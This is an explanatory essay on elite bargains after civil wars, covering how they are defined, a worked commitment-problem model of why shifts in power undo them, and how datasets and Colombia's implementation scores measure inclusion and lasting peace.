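# Inclusive and exclusive elite bargains after civil wars, and why some last

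## What an elite bargain after a civil war is, and what it means for one to last

An elite bargain is an agreement, or a series of agreements, by which the powerful people in a country explicitly redistribute power and resources among themselves. After a civil war, those people are mostly the leaders who fought it, such as a president, his generals and rebel commanders, and sometimes the traders and clan heads who financed them. They share out ministries, army commands, provinces and revenue, and in return they stop fighting one another. Some bargains hold for decades, while others break down and the war resumes. In some countries the fighting never resumes, but the stronger party takes back what it conceded, office by office, until its former enemy has nothing left of the deal.

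The definition comes from *Securing and Sustaining Elite Bargains that Reduce Violent Conflict* (Cheng, Goodhand and Meehan, 2018), which drew together 21 country studies for the British government's Stabilisation Unit. Cheng, Goodhand and Meehan criticised outside governments for concentrating on constitutions, courts and elections, often in places where nobody settles serious disputes over power through them.

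### Bargains, peace agreements and political settlements

Elites, in this literature, are people with enough political power, wealth or privilege to make or sway decisions that affect everyone else. They need not hold office, so the term covers both a minister and a man who controls a border crossing and the two hundred fighters around it. All elites have a constituency, a body of followers whom they can mobilise and whose interests they claim to represent. Their strength may come from farmers who feed and hide their fighters, from smuggling, from foreign money or from control of the state. Writers on the subject call this strength "holding power", meaning how long a group can hold out in a conflict and how much it can make its opponents suffer.

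A peace agreement is narrower than an elite bargain. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which keeps one of the standard records of the world's armed conflicts, defines a peace agreement as a formal agreement between warring parties that addresses what they say they are fighting about, which for UCDP means control of the government or of some territory. The parties may settle all or part of the dispute, or only set out a process for settling it later. UCDP calls an agreement "comprehensive" if it includes every pair of enemies, and "dyadic" if at least one warring party is missing. An elite bargain may coincide with a peace agreement, but elites can also strike a bargain in private, never write it down, and limit it to who gets the customs post.

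The term "political settlement" is more ambiguous. Di John and Putzel (2009), in *Political settlements*, used it to explain why similar formal institutions turn out so differently from one country to the next, which they traced to the contending interests behind those institutions. Jones, Elgin-Cossart and Esberg explain in *Pathways Out of Fragility* that some writers use the term for the long-running and mostly informal dealings among political actors, while others use it for a particular renegotiation, such as a power-sharing deal or a constitutional conference. They tried to keep both meanings, and defined a settlement as an agreement, principally between elites, on the distribution of power and wealth and on the rules of politics. Laws (2012), in *Political Settlements, Elite Pacts, and Governments of National Unity*, complained that scholars were treating settlements, bargains and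 peace agreements as interchangeable. A pact is a single event in a settlement that began before it and continues afterwards.

Cheng and her co-authors separate the terms even more sharply. They define the political settlement as the underlying distribution of power in a society, which results from conflict and negotiation between elites. Their definition is more useful in practice, because it is very hard to ask whether an agreement fits the settlement if the settlement is itself an agreement.

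Suppose two factions have fought a civil war. One holds the capital and the other holds the delta, where the oil is. The oil brings in $1 billion a year, which passes through the central bank. The two leaders sign a peace agreement in front of ambassadors, promising a joint cabinet and elections in three years. In the bargain they made the night before, the Capital faction gets 60 per cent of the oil income, and the Delta faction gets 40 per cent and keeps 8,000 fighters under their own commander. The political settlement is what each side could do to the other if fighting resumed now: how many men would turn out, who would sell them ammunition, and how long they could last. It can change a great deal even if the terms of both deals stay the same.

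Mismatches of this kind occur in real agreements too. The UK Government's *The centrality of political deal making*, a chapter of its guide to stabilisation, contrasts Afghanistan with Tajikistan. The 2001 Bonn agreement left out the Taliban leadership, who still had political, military and economic resources. Tajikistan's 1997 agreement largely formalised deals that political and military leaders on both sides had already made, roughly in line with their strength on the ground. According to Cheng and colleagues, the Tajik elites had also divided control of the economy among themselves, including the income from the drug trade, but the written agreement did not include this part of the bargain.

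It is hard to judge whether an agreement fits the real balance of power, because power cannot be measured directly. Inferring a poor fit from an agreement's failure explains nothing unless an observer could have identified the poor fit beforehand.

### Who is in the bargain

A bargain is inclusive if each of the main factions able to contest power gets a share of it, and exclusive if at least one gets none. Only these factions count, so a bargain can be inclusive even if most of the population has no part in it.

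The literature therefore distinguishes horizontal inclusion, which runs across rival elites, from vertical inclusion, which runs from elites down to the followers and populations they claim to represent. Heaven, Rocha Menocal and colleagues (2022), in *From Elite Bargains to (More) Open and (More) Inclusive Politics*, use "inclusive" only for horizontal inclusion and call vertical inclusion "open". If the Delta's leader spends his $400 million a year on apartments in Dubai, the bargain is inclusive but not at all open. Laws describes settlements as games on two levels, because a leader has to satisfy both the rival elites he bargains with and his own followers. If the Delta's leader cannot persuade his followers to accept the deal, he may lose command of his brigade.

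Heaven and her colleagues also distinguish inclusion in the process, which means taking part in decisions, from inclusion in the outcome, which means receiving a fair portion of power and resources. Neither guarantees the other. A former rebel may sit in the cabinet as minister of transport but have no budget and a deputy who reports to the president. A formula for allocating seats is therefore only a partial measure of inclusion. Somalia's well-known "4.5 formula" gives four major clans equal representation and the minor clans together half of one major clan's share. The minor clans combined get one ninth of the seats, but the formula doesn't show who controls the money.

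### Rents, and why armed men want them

Much of what a bargain divides is rent, which is income above what a competitive market would pay, secured through privilege, office or control of a resource. Sources of rent include a sole licence to import fuel, a padded government contract, and a mining concession that no rival could bid for. Oil is the clearest example because it often sells for far more than it costs to pump.

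Rents matter to any businessman, but an armed leader also needs them to pay his fighters. If he cannot pay them, somebody else will, and he will lose his force and soon his seat in the cabinet. Rents also give him something to lose if fighting resumes. The fuel monopoly is worth a fortune while the port is working and the police turn other importers away, but close to nothing once the docks are being shelled. Cheng and her co-authors borrow the idea of a "limited access order" from the economic historian Douglass North and his collaborators. In such an order, the state deliberately restricts who may trade or hold office so as to create rents, then shares them among the people most capable of overthrowing it. Alex de Waal, who describes some countries as political marketplaces where rulers buy the loyalty of armed elites, calls their peace deals "rental agreements", since a ruler must keep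 paying to keep that loyalty.

The money therefore goes to whoever is dangerous, whether or not he can run a port, and it helps him stay dangerous. The Delta's 40 per cent share gives it a reason to keep the peace, but the Delta can also spend the money on rifles. The payments go through a bank in the capital, so the Capital faction can easily stop them. The share's real value depends on what the Delta could do in response.

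### How the fighting ends

Elite bargains can follow civil wars that end in several different ways. In the Uppsala data, according to the *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook* (Kreutz 2021), a conflict is active in any calendar year in which fighting over government or territory, with a state on at least one side, causes at least 25 battle deaths. An episode of conflict ends when an active year is followed by one below that threshold.

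A civil war may end in victory for one side. UCDP defines this as the loser surrendering, disappearing, or losing so much military capacity that it is unlikely to start fighting again, and notes that the winner need not concede anything. The winner may still choose to share power with the loser. Even if it doesn't, it has to bargain with its own generals and financiers to keep them satisfied.

A civil war may also end with the parties negotiating a settlement of their dispute. Kreutz's scheme codes ceasefires separately, because the signatories stop fighting, and perhaps trade weapons for an amnesty, without resolving the dispute.

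Other wars die down. Kreutz classes them as ending in "low activity", meaning that any violence that continues is below the threshold. The category covers wars in which the army has almost won, as well as wars in which the rebels are regrouping, trying peaceful methods, sounding out the government about talks or fighting among themselves. In the data, the war of the GIA, an Algerian rebel group, ends this way in 2003, although the group carried out occasional attacks in the next two years and its remnants had joined another armed organisation by 2010. An ending without a treaty can still rest on accommodation. In Malaya in the 1950s, attempts at a deal with the communist insurgents failed, but the insurgency still faded. Cheng and her co-authors give much of the credit to land rights for the Chinese population, many of whom then saw more to gain from political pressure than from armed struggle.

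### Lasting peace and a lasting bargain

People who ask whether a settlement lasted may mean the peace, which lasts as long as civil war does not return, or the bargain, which lasts as long as the parties honour its terms or any replacements they have agreed on.

UCDP records the end of the fighting separately from the life of the agreement. It regards an agreement as holding while the signatories maintain its provisions, and dates its failure to the day when one of them declares it void or when violence makes clear that one of them has abandoned it. An agreement can therefore stop holding without having a date of failure. Suppose the Capital faction stops paying the 40 per cent, and the Delta's leader complains but does nothing more. The parties are no longer maintaining the provisions, but neither has declared the agreement void or resorted to violence.

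Peace can therefore continue after a bargain ends, and a bargain can also last while a war goes on. If the Capital and the Delta had excluded a third faction in the mountains, they might keep paying each other on time for years while the war there continued.

The two answers differ widely for Tajikistan. The UK Government's chapter, written some twenty years after the agreement, credits it with ending the civil war and reports little political violence since. Cheng and her co-authors write that the state violently dismantled rival centres of power after 1997, and that the bargain narrowed as elites were pushed out. Both descriptions can be true, because the peace lasted even though much of the bargain did not.

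### What can follow a shift in power

The balance of power that produced a bargain rarely stays the same. It can shift when oil prices fall, a foreign patron loses interest, or a commander dies and his sons quarrel. Suppose that five years after the deal, the Capital faction has bought drones and half of the Delta's fighters have gone home to farm. The Capital could now win a war it could not have won before. Four things may then happen to the deal.

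The Capital may keep the bargain and go on paying the $400 million. Observers can learn the most about what enforces a bargain from this outcome, but only if power really has shifted, because a faction that keeps its word to an equally strong rival may do so only because it fears defeat.

The two may renegotiate. The Delta accepts 25 per cent, say, and its remaining fighters join the national army with their ranks and pensions intact. The Delta is worse off than before, but both sides have accepted the new terms. If the shift had gone the other way, the Delta would have asked for more. Factions can renegotiate by using violence or cutting off the other side's income, as when Madhesi politicians in Nepal backed a blockade of the Indian border to press their objections to the new constitution.

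War may return if the Capital stops paying and the Delta decides to fight over the missed payments. It may also return if the Delta sees the drones arriving, expects the payments to stop eventually, and attacks while it still has a chance. This second case is one form of what theorists call the commitment problem, in which the side that is growing stronger cannot be trusted to honour the deal later.

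Or the Capital may take back what the bargain gave the Delta without a war. The payments arrive late, then stop. A prosecutor starts investigating the oil minister, and the Delta's commander accepts a post as ambassador to a distant country. The joint cabinet still meets. The Delta doesn't fight, because everyone knows it would lose.

Stripping elites of their place in a bargain can involve violence. Cheng and her co-authors use the term "conservative" competitive violence for force that those in power use to keep others out, and give the Tajik case as their example. Conflict data can miss much of this violence. UCDP's threshold is 25 battle deaths in a year, and its separate count of attacks on civilians excludes extrajudicial killings in government facilities, so it would not include deaths in prison.

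Renegotiation is also sometimes hard to tell apart from stripping. If the Delta's leader signs away fifteen points of his share because he would otherwise be jailed, he has consented only in a weak sense. It helps to ask what he received in exchange and whether he can still defend what remains. Even that may not settle the question, because a stronger party can reduce his share in stages, from 40 per cent to 25, then 10, then nothing, and get his signature each time. Any one of these cuts would probably look like a renegotiation, even though the whole series is stripping.

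## Why a shift in power can undo an agreement

If the Capital and the Delta fight, shells will damage the pipelines and leave less oil money for whoever wins. They could instead divide the income roughly as the war would have divided it, and share what they saved by not fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, complained that his fellow political scientists kept explaining wars without addressing this puzzle. An explanation has to show both that a leader expected to gain from fighting and why he could not have gained as much by negotiating.

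Fearon found two explanations for war convincing. The first is that leaders may know things about their own strength or determination that their opponents don't, and they have reason to bluff, because a side that looks strong gets better terms. Sometimes neither side can find out what the other would settle for without risking a war. The second is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even if both sides have full information and see a deal they would both prefer to fighting.

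He was writing about states, which have no police above them. A country emerging from civil war has police and courts, but one of the parties often controls them. The Delta therefore cannot sue the Capital for its oil money, just as Austria could not have sued Russia in 1914.

### Fear of the coming peace

Fearon used the example of Austria and Russia in 1914, when German and Austrian leaders feared Russia's growing military power. Even without attacking them, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and Austria would have had to accept it. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint to avoid an attack while they were still weak, but nobody could have enforced the promise, so there was little point in making it.

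In Fearon's account, a declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. Everyone can see in advance that the rising side will ask for more once it can get more. This is true even if the rising side isn't unusually greedy and its intentions are clear.

The declining side also has trouble making credible promises. If the Delta could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept a smaller share, the Capital would have no reason to demand one. But next year the Delta will prefer a smaller share to a war it will probably lose, and the Capital knows this.

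Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism operates in conflicts that look quite different. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power in one period is larger than the surplus from keeping the peace, which is the income left after each side receives what it could secure by force. First strikes are one example, because a side that talks when it could have attacked gives its opponent the chance to attack first, which lowers its own chance of winning.

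Powell also applied the argument to indivisible prizes, such as a presidency. Both sides would do better to draw lots for the office, with odds matching their chances of winning a war, than to fight for it. But the loser of the draw might refuse to accept the result.

### How large a shift it takes

A small model can show how far power has to shift before a side fights. It combines Fearon's order of moves with Powell's way of counting the losses from war.

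Suppose the oil brings in $1 billion a year indefinitely. The Delta is stronger than in the earlier example, and its chance of winning a war this year is p. Next year the Capital's drones arrive, and the Delta's chance falls to q and stays there. A war destroys a share d of the income for good, and the winner takes the rest. Both sides value a dollar next year at D dollars today, where D is a little less than one.

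A permanent income of 1 a year is then worth 1/(1 − D) today. If the Delta fights now, it can expect

p(1 − d)/(1 − D).

If it waits, the most that the Capital can give it this year is the entire income, which is 1. From next year the Capital will offer only enough to stop the Delta from fighting, which is the value of a war at the new odds. The Delta has to discount that value by D because it lies a year away. So the Delta fights now if

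p(1 − d)/(1 − D) > 1 + Dq(1 − d)/(1 − D).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − D and collecting the terms gives

(1 − d)(p − Dq) > 1 − D.

Let D be 0.9, d be 0.2 and p be 0.6. The whole stream of oil income is worth $10 billion today. A war would leave $8 billion of it, so a 60 per cent chance of winning is worth $4.8 billion to the Delta. The table shows the Delta's position for different values of q.

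| Delta's chance of winning from next year (q) | Most it can get by waiting | Payment it would need this year to keep the peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | $5.32 billion | $480 million | Peace possible |
| 0.55 | $4.96 billion | $840 million | Peace possible |
| 0.50 | $4.60 billion | $1.2 billion | War |
| 0.05 | $1.36 billion | $4.44 billion | War |

If q falls to 0.55, the left side of the inequality is 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.495), or 0.084. This is less than 0.1, so peace remains possible. If q falls to 0.50, the left side is 0.12, so the Delta fights. The threshold for q is about 0.53.

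Both sides lose from this war. With q at 0.50, the war is worth $4.8 billion to the Delta and $3.2 billion to the Capital, while a permanent equal split of the oil would be worth $5 billion to each. The Capital would gladly promise the Delta $500 million a year, but both sides know that from next year $400 million will be enough to keep the Delta from fighting, so the Delta cannot rely on getting more. The Delta would have no reason to fight if it received all of this year's income and could count on about $422 million a year afterwards, only about $22 million a year more than it can expect.

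The result depends on these assumptions:

- Each side acts as a single person, cares only about its expected income, and knows p, q, d and D.
- The shift happens once, within a year, whatever the two sides do.
- A war settles the matter permanently, and the loser gets nothing.
- The Capital cannot borrow against future oil. If it could borrow $200 million this year, it could buy peace even with q at 0.50.
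- From next year the Capital makes the offers, and the Delta can only accept or fight.

The last assumption matters a great deal. In Powell's version of the preventive-war model, the declining side makes the offers. With q at 0.50, the Delta would keep $600 million a year and offer the Capital $400 million, which is what a war would be worth to the Capital. The Delta would fight only if its chance of winning were going to fall below about 0.28.

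The results are also sensitive to patience. With D at 0.99 and the Capital making the offers, a fall from 0.60 to 0.59 is enough to cause a war, because the Capital can pay only a single year's income in advance, and that is now a tiny part of the total. If the Delta makes the offers, the fall has to be about 25 percentage points. The inequality is therefore a poor forecasting tool, although it shows what pushes a declining side towards war.

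### Disarmament

Peace agreements after civil wars often cause a large, rapid shift in power by requiring fighters to give up their weapons. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, Walter (1997) studied 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990. Seventeen involved formal peace negotiations, 94 per cent of which produced at least a draft ceasefire. Yet only about 20 per cent of civil wars ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55 per cent of wars between states. Enemies could often agree on terms but had trouble surviving the period in which they carried them out.

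When two states make peace, their armies can go home and guard the border. Enemies in a civil war have to live in one country, and Walter argued that they cannot keep separate armies in it. They have to give up their weapons and territory before anyone knows whether the new government will protect them.

Mutual disarmament weakens both sides, but it also makes any hidden weapons more important. Three hundred rifles in a government warehouse make little difference while the Delta has 8,000 armed men, but they might decide who rules the country once everyone else has disarmed. Fearon compared a similar problem to two gunslingers, each of whom would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep one another honest by threatening to retaliate, but this doesn't work when the first attack kills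 the person who would retaliate.

Walter argues that gradual disarmament only postpones the danger. At some point a group can no longer defend itself, and its enemy can wait until then to attack. Because both sides expect this, they may stop cooperating at the first suspicious delay. People may reject even a plan that looks 95 per cent safe, because they could die in the other 5 per cent. New courts and joint military commands aren't very reassuring either, since they are untested and staffed by former enemies.

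If disarmament would cut the Delta's chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.05, the Capital would have to pay it more than four years' oil income at once (bottom row of the table).

Walter probably goes too far in treating eventual disarmament as unavoidable. Two factions can agree that one of them will keep its guns and not use them, as the Delta and the Capital did with the 8,000 fighters. Having two armies creates other problems for the country, but neither faction is left defenseless at any point. Her argument is strongest where a settlement requires the parties to merge their forces.

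### Losing a share without a war

In the model, the Delta goes to war because it foresees the shift in power and can still act against it. If it does not foresee the shift, or cannot act against it, it may lose its share peacefully.

Suppose the Delta's leader expects the current balance to last. He accepts $480 million a year, which is what a war would be worth to him annually with a 60 per cent chance of winning. The next year the drones arrive, his chance drops to 50 per cent, and he accepts the Capital's offer of $400 million. A few years later his chance is 10 per cent, and he accepts $80 million. He would not gain by going to war at any stage, although he might have fought at the beginning if he had known how far his chance of winning would fall.

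Or suppose that he foresees all this but is already too weak. With the same values of D and d, a side with less than a 12.5 per cent chance of winning today will not fight, even if it is certain to lose everything next year. If its chance is 10 per cent, a war is worth $800 million to it, and the Capital can pay that amount this year and nothing afterwards. If the Delta's fighters are in camps and someone else has locked up their weapons, the Capital doesn't have to pay anything.

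Bargaining can also shift power, because a side that gains a province or a customs post becomes stronger. Fearon's example was Finland, which refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in 1939, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. But in later work that Powell describes, Fearon showed that two sides bargaining over such territory need not fight if each small transfer only slightly changes the odds of winning a war. The stronger side keeps asking for a little more, and each time the weaker side has no reason to prefer war to giving way.

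The pattern no longer holds if one transfer changes the odds abruptly, as the loss of a mountain pass might. Powell calculated how large the jump must be to make war certain when fighting destroys a share d of the income. If d is 0.2, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points. A Capital that wants to take over the Delta's territory without a war would therefore do better to take it gradually, for example one customs post at a time.

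### What could repair the bargain

The Delta could keep an army, which works in the model if the army is strong enough to keep the Delta's chance of winning above the tipping point of 0.53. But armies are expensive, and Powell points out that a government may prefer war to paying to deter an enemy for ever. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of permanently deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. The Capital might also worry that the Delta's army would grow, and the Capital would then be the side that fears losing power.

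A rising side may even want to give away some of its new strength. Fearon noted that doing so can save it from an attack while it is still weak. By an old custom of European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and Fearon interpreted the custom as serving this purpose. The Capital might put half of its drones under the Delta's command, but the Delta would have to be sure that it could keep and use them.

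A slower shift also helps. Suppose the Delta's chance of winning falls from 0.60 to 0.50 in two yearly steps of 0.05. It can then be bought off with $840 million in the first year, $800 million in the second and $400 million a year from then on. These payments all fit within the oil income, so peace is possible, whereas the same fall in a single year causes a war. The Delta ends up with the same annual share it would have had after a sudden shift, but it receives more while its chance of winning is falling.

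A veto would prevent the Capital from setting the terms alone. In the two versions of the model, the Delta gets $600 million a year when it makes the offers and $400 million when the Capital does, so an actual veto would probably give it something in between. For the veto to matter, the Capital must also lose something by ignoring it. If officials will carry out a budget that the Delta has rejected, and banks will process the payments, the veto gives the Delta very little.

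An outside enforcer can impose that cost. In the example with q at 0.50, the Capital could save about $22 million a year by cutting the promised $422 million to $400 million, so a reliable penalty larger than that would be enough to deter the cut. The enforcer would have to be able to impose it for as long as the temptation lasted. Walter found that negotiations succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms and usually failed when none did.

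The Delta might also own something that loses its value if the Capital seizes it, such as a refinery that only the Delta's engineers know how to run. If soldiers take it over, the engineers leave and production stops, so the Capital does better by letting the Delta keep the income. This protects the Delta less well from taxation than from seizure, because the Capital can demand a growing share of the profits without taking over the refinery. The protection ends once the Capital has trained its own engineers.

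### What the model leaves out

Nobody knows p or q, so a leader who overestimates the drones may start a war he didn't need, and one who underestimates them may lose his share before he notices the danger. The parties can't always correct these mistakes by talking. In Fearon's account, Russian leaders refused to compromise before the Russo-Japanese War because they thought Japan was weak. The Japanese knew more about their own army, but the Russians had no reason to believe what they said about it, and revealing their plans would have made it harder for Japan to win.

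Uncertainty is a less convincing explanation for long wars. Powell cites Fearon's finding that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After a few years of fighting, the two sides usually have a good idea of each other's strength. If they still can't settle, a commitment problem is a plausible reason.

Even so, the two problems often occur together, and it is hard to separate them in a particular war. Fearon thought that fear of Russia's growth had made German leaders more willing to risk war, but that it had not caused the First World War by itself. He also conceded that a permanent condition, such as the absence of an enforcer, cannot explain why one dispute leads to war and another doesn't. The explanation must be something that varies, such as the size of the shift or the cost of fighting, and these are difficult to measure beforehand.

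Another objection, from Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), was that existing versions of the theory explained why a declining side would start a war, but not how fighting would solve the commitment problem unless it destroyed one of the parties. This is a serious gap in explaining civil wars that end in bargains, because both sides have survived and the stronger one can still break its word.

Finally, the Delta has rival factions of its own. Powell built a separate model in which one faction controls a state and may lose control of it in peacetime. He had international wars in mind, but the reasoning also applies to an armed movement. Suppose that whoever commands the Delta takes 80 per cent of its income and leaves 20 per cent to his internal rivals. The present commander has a 30 per cent chance of keeping his position in peacetime and a 90 per cent chance if he wins a war. He can therefore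 expect, on average, 38 per cent of the Delta's income in peace and 74 per cent after a victory.

With p at 0.6 and d at 0.2, the commander will prefer peace only if the Delta gets more than 93 per cent of the oil. The Capital would rather fight than concede more than 68 per cent. No division can satisfy them both, even though the balance between the Capital and the Delta has not shifted. The commander could accept less if he could trust his rivals to look after him once he had lost his post, but he has no more reason to trust them than to trust the Capital.

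## How inclusion, implementation and lasting peace are measured

A faction's decision to fight or give way depends on its chance of winning, which nobody records. Researchers studying whether inclusive bargains last have to use things they can count, such as battle deaths, clauses in agreements, ministers and hectares of land. Even inclusion is hard to measure, since a cabinet seat may carry no power.

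### The main datasets

Kreutz's conflict termination data, from Uppsala, show how and when fighting stopped. PA-X, a collection of peace agreements at the University of Edinburgh, shows what the parties promised. Bell and Badanjak (2019) presented it in *Introducing PA-X*. The Peace Accords Matrix, kept by the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame, covers what the parties carried out. Joshi, Quinn and Regan (2015) published its yearly scores in *Annualized implementation data on comprehensive intrastate peace accords, 1989–2012*. The Power-Sharing Event Dataset, by Ottmann and Vüllers, compares promises of power-sharing with practice. Ethnic Power Relations, which Cederman, Wimmer and Min used to study why ethnic groups rebel, records who holds power, whether or not anyone has signed a peace agreement.

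| Dataset | Unit | Coverage | What coders record |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCDP conflict terminations | An episode of fighting, for a whole conflict or one pair of enemies | 1946–2019 | How it ended: peace agreement, ceasefire, government victory, rebel victory, low activity, or one side ceasing to exist |
| PA-X | A signed document | 2,257 agreements, 1990–2025 | What the text provides for, in 230 categories |
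| Peace Accords Matrix | A comprehensive accord in one year | 34 accords since 1989, for up to ten years each | How far the parties have carried out 51 types of provision |
| Power-Sharing Event Dataset | An event between a government and a rebel group | Five years after an agreement | Promises to share power, and steps that fulfil them |
| Ethnic Power Relations | An ethnic group in one year | Since 1946 | The group's access to executive power |

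PA-X is by far the largest collection of agreements, but its 2,257 documents come from just over 170 peace processes, or about 13 each. A process that produces a new text every few months therefore counts for more than one that produces a single treaty. Kapshuk (2021) found that databases disagree about when a peace process begins and ends, and describes one study that treats a series of related accords as one agreement. According to PeaceRep's *PA-X Data Files* (2026), the collection now includes some local deals from conflicts with no more than 25 battle deaths, though users can filter these out. Its compilers can include a local deal only if they can obtain the text, so the Delta's private 60/40 split of the oil would not appear.

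Chen, Lyu and Flint (2024) point out that PA-X does not record implementation. They used the Power-Sharing Event Dataset because it tracks implementation for more agreements than the Peace Accords Matrix does.

The Ethnic Power Relations dataset comes closest to measuring real power. Its coders place each politically relevant ethnic group on a scale from ruling alone, through senior and junior partnership in a coalition, down to powerlessness and active discrimination. They are supposed to ignore token ministers, which requires judgement. A bigger difficulty is that armed factions often don't correspond to ethnic groups. If the Capital gives one Delta commander a ministry and jails his cousin, who leads a rival force, their group still counts as included, even though the bargain excludes a faction that might fight.

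### What counts as a return to war

Suppose the Capital and the Delta sign their agreement, and battle deaths between them over the next ten years are 10, 4, 60, 15, 0, 0, 20, 1,300, 400 and 30. UCDP's threshold is 25 battle deaths a year for an armed conflict and 1,000 for a war. Researchers can use either threshold, and they can also choose how many years a peace must last to count as a success.

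| Years of peace required | Peace fails at 25 deaths in a year | Peace fails at 1,000 deaths in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Success | Success |
| 5 | Failure | Success |
| 10 | Failure | Failure |

Neither threshold is obviously right, because sixty deaths might result from a drunken battle between two garrisons that both leaders want to forget, or from the first attack of the next war. If peace only has to last a short time to count as a success, many settlements that later collapse will qualify. Adedokun (2017), in *Post-conflict peacebuilding*, lists wars that resumed after three years in Angola, ten in Haiti and 33 in Iraq.

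The 25 deaths must also occur between the same two enemies. If two rebel groups each fight the government and 20 people die in each case, UCDP records no conflict despite the 40 deaths, according to a footnote to its definition. Kreutz's coders have no category for missing data and enter a doubtful year as a year without conflict, so their errors probably tend to overstate peace.

Estimates of how often civil war returns differ partly for these reasons. *Why Peace Endures* (Caplan 2017) reports that 59 of the 105 countries with a civil war between 1945 and 2013 relapsed at some point, and cites another estimate of 40 per cent within a decade. Both can be correct because the first allows much more time for relapse. The choice of civil war list seems to matter less. *Sustaining the Peace After Civil War* (Mason 2007) compares one list of 108 civil wars in 54 countries, another of 124 in 69,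 and a third of 151 in 75. On each list, about half the countries had more than one war.

The relapse rate is the share of countries with a past civil war that fight again, which differs from the share of new conflicts that occur in such countries. If 50 countries have had a civil war and nine of them fight again, while one other country has its first, 90 per cent of the new conflicts are repeats but only 18 per cent of the 50 countries have relapsed. Adedokun cites Walter's finding that 90 per cent of conflicts begun since 2000 were in countries that had already had a civil war, up from 57 per cent in the 1970s, as a sign that relapse is even more common than the usual estimates suggest. The finding does not by itself show this, because it measures the share of new conflicts, which also tends to rise as more countries have had a civil war.

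### Survival analysis

A peace that began four years ago may last another forty or end next month. Statisticians call such a case censored because observation stops before the peace ends. Counting it as a success overstates the success of recent agreements, while dropping it discards four years of information. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, includes the case for only the period in which it was observed.

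The central quantity is the hazard, here the chance that war returns in a given year among countries still at peace when that year begins. In a hypothetical group of 20 settlements, four collapse in the first year, so the hazard is 20 per cent. Two of the remaining 16 collapse in the second year, a hazard of 12.5 per cent. Four others are so recent that their data end after the second year. Ten enter the third year and one collapses, a hazard of 10 per cent. The estimated chance of surviving all three years is 0.80 × 0.875 × 0.90, or 63 per cent. Treating the four recent cases as successes would give 65 per cent, and leaving them out would give 56 per cent.

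The hazard falls each year in this example, and Mason reports the same pattern in several studies of real wars. Peace may become more stable over time, as people rebuild houses and fighters find other work. Or the fragile settlements may collapse first, so that those that last ten years were stronger from the start.

Many researchers use a Cox proportional hazards model to compare kinds of settlement. DFID's *Analysis of Post Conflict Stabilization*, a study for Britain's former aid ministry, used one alongside six country case studies. The model estimates how much a given feature raises or lowers the hazard. If inclusive deals had a hazard ratio of 0.5, a country that would otherwise have a 10 per cent risk of war in some year would have a 5 per cent risk. In its basic form, the model assumes that this ratio is the same in year one and year fifteen, which is doubtful for elite bargains.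 A seat in the cabinet might do a lot to keep the Delta peaceful while it still has 8,000 fighters, but make no difference once it has none. Researchers can let the ratio change over time, but a few dozen accords provide little data for estimating that change.

### Scoring Colombia's accord

Implementation can be measured by scoring each commitment in a peace accord. The Kroc Institute does this for the accord that the Colombian government signed in November 2016 with the FARC, a guerrilla army whose more than 13,600 fighters then handed in their weapons. The institute has split the accord into 578 commitments (588 in its first report). Peace Insight's *Understanding the implementation of the Colombian peace agreement* describes the scale, which gives each commitment 0 for no progress, 1 for minimal progress, 2 for intermediate progress or 3 for completion.

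By November 2025 the parties had completed 36 per cent of the commitments, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Navigating the shift*. Nearly 43 per cent were at the minimal stage or had not begun. The parties had completed 13 per cent of the commitments on gender and 14 per cent of those on ethnic communities.

Most of the progress came early. Infobae's *Acuerdo de Paz* (2026) lists 21 completed commitments in December 2016, 127 in July 2018, 149 in March 2020 and 191 in March 2024. Kroc compared the agreement with other accords and found that social reforms generally take longer than security programmes (University of Notre Dame, *Kroc Institute identifies Colombia's next steps in fourth peace implementation report*), so the slowdown need not mean that later governments were less willing. But the difference in timing is still a problem, because the FARC's main concession was to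 disarm, which it did quickly and could not easily undo, while the government had twelve years to hand out land.

Measuring implementation as a percentage of commitments also gives a promise about radio stations the same weight as a promise about farmland. The accord promised three million hectares to farmers without land. Blu Radio's *A diez años del acuerdo de paz, tierras y sustitución de cultivos* cites figures from the Fundación Ideas para la Paz, a Colombian research organisation, which found 2.09 million hectares in the state's land fund. Officials can cite this as progress, since it is 70 per cent of the target. But farmers, who need registered titles to get loans, had received them for between 87,672 and 98,148 hectares, depending on the agency counting, or about 3 per cent of the target.

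The Comptroller General's figures are also hard to interpret. Caracol Radio's *Contraloría tras 10 años del Acuerdo Final* (2026) reported in July that the state had spent 65 per cent of the financial target but closed only 30 per cent of the gap in conditions that the accord targeted. In November Infobae, also citing the Comptroller, put spending at 37 per cent of what the accord needs over its 15 years. The two probably use different totals. Caracol Radio reported that finishing the land distribution would take 47 years at the current pace, while MercoPress' *El acuerdo de paz de Colombia cumple diez años con un 36%* (2026), also citing the Comptroller, put it at about 400. The first estimate implies roughly 60,000 hectares a year and the second about 7,000, so the result depends on which years are used to calculate the pace.

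Colombia's Ombudsman has argued against judging implementation only by laws passed, money assigned and meetings held. Blu Radio's *Acuerdo de Paz* gives an example from her office's review. Villagers in the areas worst hit by the war helped draw up 33,007 local projects, of which 65 per cent have an official route to completion. In the areas her staff examined, only 5 to 10 per cent of the projects with such a route are finished.

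Ranking Colombia's 36 per cent completion below, say, 80 per cent completion of a short agreement on amnesties and army posts would be unfair. Kroc considers the Colombian accord more comprehensive than any other since 1989, so completing a third of it may involve more change than completing most of a modest one. The score also mixes horizontal with vertical inclusion. A former FARC commander could get everything the accord promised him while the landless farmers he claimed to represent got nothing, or the reverse.

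### Whether implementation keeps the peace

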